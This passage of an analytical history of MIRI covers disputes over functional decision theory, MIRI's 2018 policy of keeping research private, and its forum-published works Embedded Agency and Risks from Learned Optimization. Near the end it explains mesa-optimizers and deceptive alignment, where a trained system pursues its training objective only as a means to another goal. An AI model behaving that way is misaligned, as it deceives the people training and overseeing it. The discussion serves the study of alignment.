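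Levinstein's training probably helped. He knew which versions of CDT a referee would expect to see, and the paper addresses them. But the two papers had different referees and made different claims, and top journals reject most submissions, so this one comparison can't show how much having a co-author from a philosophy department helped.

### MacAskill's critique and the replies

The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2019) set out his objections to FDT in a LessWrong post, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Carl Shulman had prompted him to write it as a quick way to find out why people around LessWrong took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists did not. MacAskill warned that the note was sloppier than a philosophy paper and said he was "not much of a decision theorist" himself.

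MacAskill's main example takes Schwarz's worry about blackmail to an extreme. You are the last person alive and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there because she predicted that you would go right. If she had predicted that you would go left, she would have put no bomb there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking the left box, even with the bomb in it, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thought any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the best action when you know for certain what each one will bring.

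Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, replied at length. He compared someone who finds the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor. The loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake. A MIRI employee who had edited the Damascus paper gave another example, in which a predictor offers you a bet on a coin flip. You win $2 if you call it correctly and owe $1 if you don't, but she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid up after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar if you lose, but anyone who would do so can never collect the $2.

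These replies show that it is better to be the sort of person who takes the left box or hands over the dollar. MacAskill could agree, since he distinguished the best disposition to have from the best act to perform, and suggested using CDT to judge each separately. On his view, in some circumstances the right sort of person cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act. Demski rejected this separation because he thought the best procedure for making decisions should also pick the best acts. They disagree mainly about this, and more examples of either kind are unlikely to settle it.

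MacAskill also argued that FDT gives no definite answer in many cases. A predictor might, for instance, guess how many boxes you will take from your nationality, if Scots tended to take one and the English two. That predictor would not be running anything like your reasoning, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one was a large part of the case for the theory. Demski was fairly comfortable with that result. MacAskill's point that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function is harder to answer. A foreign calculator might put a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none, and leave it out where ours has one. It could be computing a different function, or its makers could use the sign the other way round.

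Demski conceded that the lack of an account of impossible suppositions was a grave difficulty, though he thought CDT would ultimately face it too. MIRI's work on logical induction helped with part of it, but had so far produced only a theory closer to EDT. He agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" by not rigorously defining a fair problem in at least a simple setting, where he believed it could be done. He added that FDT was an umbrella term for several of MIRI's theories, and that its vagueness was "partly by design". That may be sensible in a research program, but a referee would naturally count it as a fault in a paper. Demski's concessions suggest that Schwarz's complaints did not rest on an outsider's misunderstanding.

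### Discussion since 2020

Academic philosophers seem to have taken up FDT only occasionally since the Damascus paper. Some cite it as one of several theories that respond to Ahmed's coin. In the references to his 2022 post, Schwarz listed FDT alongside older work by Fisher, Edward McClennen, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn, as he had wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to do. A reader of MacAskill's critique thought that Brian Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* looked like a version of FDT, though a resemblance would not be evidence that FDT influenced Hedden.

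Most of the argument over FDT has stayed on forums. LessWrong posts defending or attacking the theory appeared in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and in June and July 2026. The forum debate has not always helped FDT's reputation among philosophers. The person who shared Schwarz's account on LessWrong, in a post also called *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, declined to comment on Schwarz's blog because of "his confusion about the theory". In October 2022 Schwarz told another critic that the "hubris" of FDT's defenders was another reason the theory was not gaining ground in academic philosophy.

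Schwarz did engage with people who brought him new problems. That November a commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote. Schwarz turned this into a case with three human pilots who have the same information and must vote to continue or divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, in which case something has probably gone wrong and it is safer to divert. CDT therefore seems to recommend that every pilot vote to divert, even on a flight where nothing is wrong. Schwarz found this "perplexing" and said such a case would be fairly easy to set up in real life. He had previously written that he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, went wrong.

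### Stuart Armstrong's seven journals

People discussing MIRI's publishing record sometimes mention a longer series of rejections, which Stuart Armstrong described in an online conversation with Wei Dai. Armstrong had sent a paper to seven philosophy journals, one after another: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and the *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright and others asked for revisions. He rewrote it, but all seven eventually rejected it, sometimes narrowly.

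The paper set out Armstrong's own anthropic decision theory, not FDT or any other MIRI theory. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, although he was also a MIRI research associate. Anthropic reasoning deals with evidence about one's own place in the world. Suppose someone puts you to sleep and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they wake you once, and if tails, they wake you twice, but the second time you don't remember the first. Philosophers have argued about what probability you should give to heads when you wake. Armstrong thought this question had no meaningful answer, and that they should instead ask what you ought to decide.

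He said the referees either found the paper unimportant or were committed to the approach it rejected. Others said he had explained it badly but disagreed about which parts. He had expected to find a publisher eventually, but he knew the paper fell between established specialties. He also acknowledged that he had told specialists their question was meaningless and had not cited the work on probability and decision theory that might have supported him. Dai suggested trying that next.

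Dai had given up on academic publishing much earlier, over work unrelated to MIRI. As an intern at an industrial research lab, he spent a month or two writing up an improvement to a widely used cryptographic method, with help from a former professor. A leading conference rejected the paper, with comments so short that he couldn't tell how to improve it. He concluded that his time was better spent posting ideas to a mailing list, where interested people would respond at once.

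Another participant asked whether these stories could explain MIRI's own record. They don't show what happened to papers that MIRI wrote, but Armstrong's shows that a post at Oxford and repeated rewriting were not enough to get a paper published when the referees thought it asked the wrong question. MIRI's staff had described this difficulty in 2016. Levinstein and Soares avoided it by starting from a puzzle that CDT's defenders were already trying to solve, and they published in one of the seven journals that had turned Armstrong down.

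## The 2017 and 2018 decisions to keep research private

In a 2017 strategy update, MIRI recommended *Cheating Death in Damascus* to its supporters and announced that some of its newest research would stay private. By November 2018, most of what its researchers found was private by default. MIRI reached that policy in steps, beginning with a decision to do less outreach.

### From less outreach to nondisclosure

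In the summer of 2016, MIRI was still trying to get closer to other researchers. In July, it said it would spend about half its time on a new agenda, led by Jessica Taylor, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. In August, MIRI (2016) listed "stronger ties to the wider research community" as its third priority, after technical progress and hiring.

By then, others had begun making the case for safety to machine learning researchers. In June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. One was how to stop a system from earning a high score without doing what its designers wanted. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described the paper as a collaboration between scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. All four advisers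 who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy that year were among the paper's six authors.

In a public question-and-answer session in October, MIRI (2016) suggested that this paper might have marked a turning point. Some prominent AI researchers had told MIRI's staff that they had long shared its concerns but felt uncomfortable saying so until very recently. The staff also thought that safety researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford often had "a comparative advantage over us" in talking to skeptics. MIRI therefore cut back its broad outreach and spent the time working more closely with people it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, though it was not yet keeping anything private.

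MIRI decided in the spring of 2017 to keep some of its work private. Senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, might arrive sooner than they had expected. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field, and to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, in their view without any new conceptual breakthrough. They changed their estimates only moderately, and MIRI still thought there was a medium to high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

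MIRI wanted to spend the year on some "very preliminary and exploratory" directions and did not know whether the results would also help people build more powerful AI. It planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, then reassess. Privacy would reduce the risk of bringing AGI closer, and researchers would not have to weigh the safety of publishing each new result. MIRI also endorsed a general norm that research groups should, when in doubt, withhold results that might hasten AGI.

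That December, MIRI (2017) listed "research closure" among the qualities it would want in any project that built AGI, along with good security and trustworthy leadership. It did not think any existing project had every quality on the list. It still planned to share new insights with leading developers, so closure did not necessarily mean withholding every result from outsiders.

MIRI also left private work out of its public progress ratings. Its forecasts for 2017 covered only public-facing research. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant forecast progress in each area on a scale from 1 to 5, leaving out anything MIRI did not expect to release soon. In a belated review of 2017, MIRI (2018) wrote that it had been "increasingly adopting" nondisclosure since early 2017. The November 2018 policy therefore extended a practice that was already nearly two years old.

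Under the policy, MIRI needed a reason to release a result, usually a specific benefit it expected for safety. MIRI reported in *2018 in review* (2019) that a larger share of the year's work was private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts. MIRI made no public forecasts for 2019 because it could not easily predict what it would disclose.

### What the new research was

Soares described the private work only in general terms. It grew out of separate ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier. MIRI was now writing software to test its researchers' intuitions, whereas its agent foundations work had been almost entirely mathematical.

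One of MIRI's aims was to find new foundations for optimization. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small changes to a network's internal numbers, each meant to reduce its errors. These networks can work very well without anyone understanding how. MIRI hoped to find a method that people could apply as widely, even if it was slower or less convenient, and that produced systems that were easier to understand and to direct at a chosen goal. MIRI also wanted to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software.

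The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler checks, before a program runs, that each part produces the kind of output the next part needs. Soares told potential recruits that they would get clear feedback, such as whether their code passed this check or whether they had a proof. But researchers can write code that passes the check and still learn nothing about alignment. Soares expected most outsiders to see the work as only of academic interest, and said the new algorithms would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon".

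Bensinger (2018) of MIRI started a LessWrong discussion of the announcement under the title *On MIRI's new research directions*. One reader there doubted that a different method would make such systems much easier to understand, arguing that a program that recognizes cats has to be complicated whichever method produces it. Outsiders could not check whether MIRI had an answer.

Meanwhile, MIRI had reduced its work on the 2016 machine learning agenda, which it had found less tractable than its other research. The researchers working on it moved on to other projects.

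The new work also changed whom MIRI needed to hire. Agent foundations had required an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to the software even without a doctorate or research experience. MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff by the end of 2019. In November 2018, it announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer (MIRI 2018). Papers are less useful for recruiting programmers to Berkeley than for attracting mathematicians who might work on a problem from their own universities.

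### Why MIRI put deconfusion first

The 2018 policy makes little sense without MIRI's idea of deconfusion. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that without this idea most of its efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Soares used infinity to explain what he meant by "deconfusion". At ten, he could not think coherently about why 8 plus infinity is still infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of the equation. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were equally confused. By 20 he no longer was, although he was not a better mathematician than they had been, because others had since worked out the right concepts and he could learn them.

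Soares thought AI researchers were still at the earlier stage. A program that plays Go does not seem likely to take over the world, however much computing power it has, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world would involve. It can't require a correct picture of physics, because ancient people reasoned about the world without one. A hunter-gatherer who thinks a forest is full of spirits seems to have a model of reality, while a program with a perfect model of a chessboard does not. Soares could not state the difference precisely, and he thought someone would have to do so before anyone could name this part of the alignment problem.

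He worried that people could build AGI without ever resolving such questions. Natural selection produced human brains without anyone understanding how they work. It favored only the spread of genes, yet people now use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly produce a powerful system with goals other than the ones its developers trained it to pursue.

MIRI's focus on deconfusion also explains why it thought outreach could wait. According to Soares, scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it could discuss it without talking nonsense, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then spread the clearer concepts quickly. He thought such concepts usually came from small groups. If he was right, MIRI could do more for the field by finding them than by talking to more people before it had them.

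### The five reasons

Several staff members wrote the 2018 announcement, and Soares endorsed it. He said he was explaining how he saw the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade every rational person.

*Haste.* Soares thought AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and did not know how long MIRI had. He also expected researchers to have to clear up some confusions before they could start on others. This makes the time of the few people already working on them especially valuable. Haste favors secrecy only if publishing takes more time than outsiders' help would save. Otherwise, a group in a hurry might publish everything in the hope that others would help.

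*The low value of half-formed ideas.* Soares compared MIRI's current research to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electrical and magnetic effects by following an intuition that he could not put into mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed hundreds of pages of Faraday's work in a few equations. Soares argued that practical scientists could ignore the notes and wait for the equations. But he also wrote that Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shared his notes only within an institute, Maxwell would have had to work there to read them. MIRI was in effect betting that its own staff would include someone who could put its ideas into mathematics.

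Soares had also often met people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood their purpose. He concluded that these readers weren't getting much from his writing. He could equally have concluded that they needed better explanations, and he admitted in a footnote that he and other senior staff had never been especially good at explaining their work.

In October 2016, a MIRI staff member had already named the time spent writing up results and proposals as a candidate for MIRI's biggest mistake of the year. Yet in 2017 MIRI thought the benefits of writing up a result would often outweigh the drawbacks, and in 2018 Soares still said that writing *Logical Induction* had made its authors less confused. So MIRI could hope to save time mainly by not having to persuade a wide audience. Soares reported that people don't notice how much effort they spend imagining others' reactions until they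 go into a closed room and promise themselves that nothing will leave it. He compared this to startups that work in secret before launching a product, but did not consider the gain in focus a major reason for keeping research private.

He added that perhaps his "main discomfort" with trying to publish papers was that he knew of no AI venue where authors could report that they used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once someone has stated it, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. He also apologized for his own academic papers, which he thought did a "pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him. The Open Philanthropy reviewers had noticed the same problem two years earlier, when they could not see why anyone would want some of MIRI's results.

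Soares's complaint about AI venues is fair for machine learning conferences, but MIRI could also publish in other fields. Philosophers regularly publish papers whose main contribution is a clearer concept, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus*. TARK accepted the short version of *Logical Induction*, which began with a confusion philosophers had already described in print. That is roughly the kind of opening Soares said AI venues gave him no chance to write.

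MIRI did not know whether a better understanding of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated both possibilities with examples from mathematics.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so small errors build up during a calculation. In interval arithmetic, a program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. For a number between 1.99 and 2.01, it gives a square root between about 1.410 and 1.418. The bounds show the user how large the error could be, but they don't make the calculation faster, so inventing interval arithmetic would not help anyone build a more powerful computer. If MIRI's insights were like this, Soares wanted to spread them as widely as possible once they were clear enough to explain.

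Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, even though probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to build optimizers that people can direct might likewise inspire new ways to build powerful ones. Soares thought that nobody could tell in advance whether a piece of deconfusion would have this effect, and that this justified caution and "potentially very long delays".

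*Freer thinking.* Soares said that he and others had noticed themselves avoiding promising ideas, before working them out, for fear of helping capabilities research. MIRI had experimented with closed retreats and closed rooms, in which everyone knew that no idea would leave except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and had wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and ask whether it was dangerous only when someone wanted to release it. Soares thought this helped even when the fear turned out to be silly.

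This is the only reason for which MIRI had run anything like a test, and the test was weak. It relied on researchers' reports about their own thinking. The researchers knew what the closed room was for, and being away from email and meetings could also have affected their thinking. MIRI reported no comparison with open retreats and no count of useful ideas. The researchers' reports are still believable. David Manheim, a commenter on LessWrong, said that biosecurity researchers face a similar problem, because talking publicly about how to prevent an attack could give someone the idea for one. He agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one can discuss has a real drawback.

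Even so, the retreats mainly support the case for private discussion. MIRI could have kept its conversations private and still published finished results unless someone objected. It would probably answer that researchers who expect to publish will start worrying early, and that it is harder to stop a paper already under way than to not start it.

### What MIRI expected to lose

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

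- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them by working with them.
- It would no longer speed up outside researchers by sharing insights as they came.
- It would get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

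MIRI planned to reduce the first drawback through workshops, internships and direct recruiting. Soares was not very worried about the loss to outsiders. He expected MIRI to face the other drawbacks in full.

One LessWrong commenter, who planned to write a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI will do, said it would be frustrating to spend it rediscovering something MIRI already knew, though he understood the decision. Another, Donald Hobson, pointed out that a student who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its current work. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes whenever it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would not need a formal paper.

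Another reader pointed out that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He thought these had little in common and that conflating them caused unnecessary confusion. Whether or not he was right, a group trying to clarify its own concepts needs this kind of criticism, and he could offer it only because Soares had published something. Ben Pace called the nondisclosure policy "a very bad strategy from the perspective of outreach" and of building a research field, but thought it made sense for an organization whose only aim was research progress.

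According to Soares, MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these costs. Two things had since changed. MIRI had seen outreach as more of its own job until a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought many AI researchers into the discussion of long-term risk. It had also been short of money, but in 2017 it raised $5.8 million, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42 percent of that came in cryptocurrency during a price boom, and another $1.25 million came from the Open Philanthropy grant that *Logical Induction* had helped to win.

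### Could the work be both useless and dangerous?

Soares argued that machine learning researchers had no use for MIRI's theories, and also that MIRI's insights might help them build more powerful AI. Both can be true, because someone might build on an insight five or ten years later even if researchers have no use for it now. The two claims also fit different projects. Logical induction is far too slow to run, but engineers would have an obvious reason to copy a widely applicable alternative to gradient descent.

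But if capabilities researchers could develop an idea over ten years, safety researchers could too, and they would probably start first, because most of MIRI's close readers already cared about alignment. In October 2016, MIRI's staff recognized that its results might help people build unsafe AI, but they also suggested that sharing ideas early enough might draw researchers toward safety, or toward kinds of AI that are easier to align. By 2018, MIRI saw the early stage of its work as a reason to keep it private.

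MIRI's best reply is that it can release a secret result later but can't make a published one secret again. Waiting is therefore sensible if a result has little immediate value and an unknown risk. Soares acknowledged that waiting gives other people less time to build on the result and that they may waste effort rediscovering it. This reply therefore supports a delay while MIRI works out what a result could lead to, but not keeping it secret indefinitely.

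Logical induction is a partial test of MIRI's ability to predict danger. In 2015 Soares predicted that such a theory would bring AGI closer, and MIRI tried "paranoidly", in Salamon's word, to make sure it wasn't dangerous before publishing it in 2016. By 2018 it was Soares's main example of something practitioners did not use. Two years is too short to prove his prediction wrong, but nothing had yet happened to support it. This fits his view that the effects of such work are hard to foresee, and it means that MIRI's fears about a particular result deserve only modest weight.

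### Why would shorter timelines favor secrecy?

In 2017, MIRI began keeping its exploratory work private, just after concluding that AGI might come sooner than it had thought. In 2018, Soares wrote that the worry about advancing AI capabilities matters less if deep learning is already close to producing AGI, because new theoretical ideas would have little time to influence how people build it.

The expected harm from publishing a result is roughly p × t × v, where p is the probability that the result speeds up AGI, t is how much time is lost if it does, and v is how much that time is worth to safety researchers. If AGI is closer, p and t are probably smaller, because an idea has fewer years in which to spread. But v may be larger, since a year matters more when ten are left than when fifty are. MIRI's concern in 2017 that hastening AGI could leave less time for alignment research was about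 v, while Soares's point in 2018 was about p. MIRI did not estimate p, t or v, so its announcements do not show which effect is larger.

MIRI reasonably answered that it did not know when AGI would come. Its staff disagreed, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Even after the 2017 revision, MIRI thought there was a good chance of at least 18 more years, which is long enough for an idea to spread. Shorter timelines also made publication less useful, because MIRI expected fewer important new AI developers to appear before AGI and could try to reach the existing ones directly.

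MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent is harder to reconcile with its expectation that AGI would come sooner. MIRI had said in 2017 that if AGI came early, it would probably resemble existing machine learning systems, yet it then reduced its work on aligning such systems. Soares answered that an AGI built on similar principles would be too opaque to align, even after major improvements in its reliability. On that view, new foundations were necessary however long they took. But secrecy about them would mostly be useful if AGI were still far away, which would also give the losses of recruits, feedback and donors the most time to accumulate.

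### Why did Soares accept the risk in 2015?

In *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) gave a fuller reason for publishing than his preference for ten years of solid work over twenty years of hacks. He saw only two routes to a good outcome. Either someone would build an aligned AI powerful enough to stop unsafe ones from rapidly improving themselves, or the world would coordinate on a very large scale. Both looked hard to him, but the first seemed slightly more promising, and it required the kind of theory MIRI was working on.

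Otherwise, he expected things to end badly almost regardless of what MIRI published. If its research helped someone build an unsafe AI, the effect would mostly be "just making the losses happen sooner". Suppose MIRI's research would raise humanity's chance of a good outcome from 5 to 10 percent but make AGI arrive five years earlier. Soares would choose to do the research, because he would value the doubled chance of a good outcome more than the five years.

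This is more compatible with the later policy than it seems. In 2015 Soares compared doing research with doing none, while in 2018 MIRI compared public research with private research. If private work raises the chance of a good outcome as much as public work does, without bringing AGI closer, it is better by his 2015 standard too. That is probably MIRI's best defense, and it depends on private research being about as productive as public research.

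Soares predicted that the nondisclosure policy would produce a "significant net speed-up", but his evidence was MIRI's experience of working privately so far, including the closed retreats. A speed-up would have been hard to believe in 2015, when MIRI had three researchers and hoped for results from outsiders. By 2018 it had more staff, more money and work that it could give to engineers.

Private research also has to reach the people who build AGI before it can help. In 2016, MIRI's staff said they had good relationships with many of the leading teams. They expected those teams to adopt any alignment tool that an expert could easily see was useful, but deconfusion is not that kind of tool. Soares thought many people who eventually agreed with MIRI had needed months or years of exposure to its views, and developers would get less exposure if MIRI published less.

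### Which reasons depended on academia

If reviewers had admired MIRI's papers in 2018 and machine learning researchers had wanted more of them, the second reason for withholding research, about half-formed ideas, would have been much weaker. Soares said that withholding research would have felt "a lot more costly" if other people had been talking about the same confusions and had been as concerned about them. His complaint about AI venues would also have disappeared. MIRI would still have needed time to explain its ideas, but less, because it would not have had to justify its basic outlook in every paper.

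MIRI would have had just as much need to work quickly, although it would have had a reason to spend some time on willing collaborators. The fear of helping capabilities research would have been stronger, because more skilled readers would have been looking for ways to use each result. Researchers who held back from pursuing ideas because of that fear would have had more reason to do so.

Academia's indifference also can't explain why MIRI withheld results from people who wanted them. If reviewers and conferences had been the only problem, MIRI could have stopped writing papers and posted rough notes on the Alignment Forum, as it already did with some of its work. The student with the dissertation and the trainees Hobson had in mind would have read them there. MIRI kept the new research from these readers too, because it worried about advancing AI capabilities and believed its researchers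 thought better in private.

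## Public work that bypassed peer review

Around the time of the 2018 policy, MIRI released two long works on the Alignment Forum. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, restated the agent foundations agenda. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, discussed neural networks that might acquire goals of their own. Both were still only preprints in January 2025, according to Garrabrant's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography. If skipping peer review kept MIRI's ideas on forums, neither work should have spread much beyond them.

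### The Alignment Forum as a place to publish

According to the wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*, a test version of the forum opened in July 2018 and the full site on October 29, less than a month before MIRI announced its policy of nondisclosure by default. The forum's founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but they now thought an online forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review.

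In *An Alignment Journal*, the organizers of a new peer-reviewed journal for alignment research acknowledge that online distribution is extremely fast and that a few papers get deep scrutiny. But they call the feedback "extremely uneven" and say that experts often look closely at only the most popular work. Universities give researchers little credit for this kind of reviewing. The organizers' complaint is plausible, though they have an obvious interest in finding fault with the alternatives to a journal.

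The forum helped MIRI recruit. In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI advised people who wanted to work on agent foundations to join discussions there and on LessWrong, because it usually hired people it had gotten to know through such channels.

Posting forum work as a preprint too can affect whether surveys of research count it. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a 2020 collection of research on the safety of transformative AI, included unreviewed manuscripts from preprint servers in its main statistics but left out forum posts because its coverage of them was too haphazard.

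### Embedded Agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, is in the same position. The paper contrasts Alexei with Emmy, a robot inside the world she is trying to change.

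Emmy's situation leads to four groups of problems, three of which mostly regroup the topics of MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Decision theory* is about what it means for her to choose the best action when her choice is itself a fact about the world. *Embedded world-models*, which include logical uncertainty, are about how she can reason about a world larger than she is. *Robust delegation* covers trust in a smarter successor, corrigibility and learning human values. The fourth, *subsystem alignment*, is about her own parts, since a powerful search she sets up to find solutions might produce something that works against her. The new claim was that all four come from the same difficulty, that nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of its environment.

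One of their examples shows how strange the difficulty can be. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that searches for proofs about what it will get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though it seems certain to take the $10. The argument concerns the statement P, "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

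1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find the proof and take the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent gets $5, as the first half requires. It does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

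Every step is valid, and more thinking won't help the agent. The trouble comes from reasoning about an action the agent can prove it won't take, which is also the main unsolved problem in functional decision theory.

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, first appeared in 2018 as both a hand-drawn series of posts and a longer text, according to MIRI's page on the work. A lightly rewritten preprint followed in February 2019, and they substantially updated every version in August 2020. They don't seem to have written the preprint for a journal, since they called it an "informal survey", kept the characters Alexei and Emmy, and cited LessWrong posts.

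### Learned optimization

The other work, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), grew out of subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant had cited it under a working title, "The Inner Alignment Problem". The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or something similar for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything.

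Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches for network settings that score well on an objective the developers choose. In principle, it could find a network that also optimizes, by making plans and picking those that best serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*. Developers do not choose the mesa-objective, because training favors networks only for how well they perform.

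Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent whose goal was to reach red things would earn the same reward in these mazes, so its score would not show which goal it had learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that were not doors, it might navigate skillfully to the red objects. Its abilities would have carried over, but it would be using them for the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the mesa-objective to the training objective *inner alignment*. They were especially worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal.

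In 2019 this was mostly a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues could cite networks with a built-in planning procedure and others that had learned to optimize, but they admitted that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers were "very poorly understood".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" had five co-authors, of whom only Garrabrant was on MIRI's staff. Hubinger had been a MIRI intern, and the other three were outside collaborators. Hubinger published the paper on the Alignment Forum as a sequence dated May 31, 2019, with a post for each section, and the preprint came out in June. MIRI had announced this plan in its review of 2018, without mentioning a journal or conference. The preprint thanks 13 people by name for comments on earlier versions, including Christiano, Leike and Armstrong. So the paper had plenty of informal review, though much of it came from people who already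 worked on AI risk.

The paper also accounted for much of MIRI's public progress that year. Garrabrant had forecast progress in the four areas of *Embedded Agency* on his scale of 1 to 5. Decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, world-models 1 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Only subsystem alignment matched its forecast of 2, which MIRI credited largely to the learned optimization paper.

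### Hubinger's exemption from the policy

Hubinger joined MIRI's staff in November 2019, a year after nondisclosure became the default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (2019), he wrote that his research would "remain public by default", and that MIRI had agreed his agenda was a reasonable exception. He wanted to collaborate with both safety researchers and the wider machine learning community, and thought this required sharing his work. He would still check results for possible harm before releasing them.

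In a comment on the post, which MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) attributes to him, Soares said that this fitted the policy. If everyone involved in a project thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without "a bunch of bureaucracy". This rule sounds much looser than the process MIRI had described in 2018 for letting ideas out of its closed retreats. Soares expected the policy to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing. He added that machine learning rewards publication so heavily that people often judge a result safe without enough evidence.

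Another commenter, who worked at LessWrong, was glad that Hubinger would keep writing publicly. Using MIRI as an example, the commenter had recently advised a friend not to "accept secrets lightly", because people who hold them may find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all.

The exemption shows that MIRI did not apply the same rule to all its work, so nondisclosure can't explain why Hubinger's later work bypassed peer review, or why *Embedded Agency*, which was public from the start, did too.

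### Academic work on embedded agents

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) used the idea of an embedded agent to study continual learning, in which an agent has to keep adapting because it is too small to learn the best behaviour once and for all. When Lewandowski posted the paper online, he noted that NeurIPS had accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers.

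Researchers usually create this situation by limiting an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues thought such limits could be arbitrary, so they considered an agent inside its world. Conway's Game of Life is one world that meets their conditions. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbors. Patterns on the grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch could in theory contain an agent, and the world around that patch would always be larger.

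They then defined a score called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but that the agent can predict from experience. An agent that stops learning scores poorly. In their tests, ordinary deep networks struggled to maintain their scores, while deep linear networks, a simpler kind, scored higher as their size increased.

Lewandowski and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant for the point that researchers usually leave an agent's place in its environment out of the problem. Their agent, like Emmy, is smaller than its world and made of the same stuff. But they also give it defined inputs and outputs, and prove that under certain conditions its situation is equivalent to a standard one in reinforcement learning. Demski and Garrabrant had listed the lack of well-defined input and output channels as one reason Emmy's case was hard, so the paper uses their idea but avoids much of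 what MIRI found confusing.

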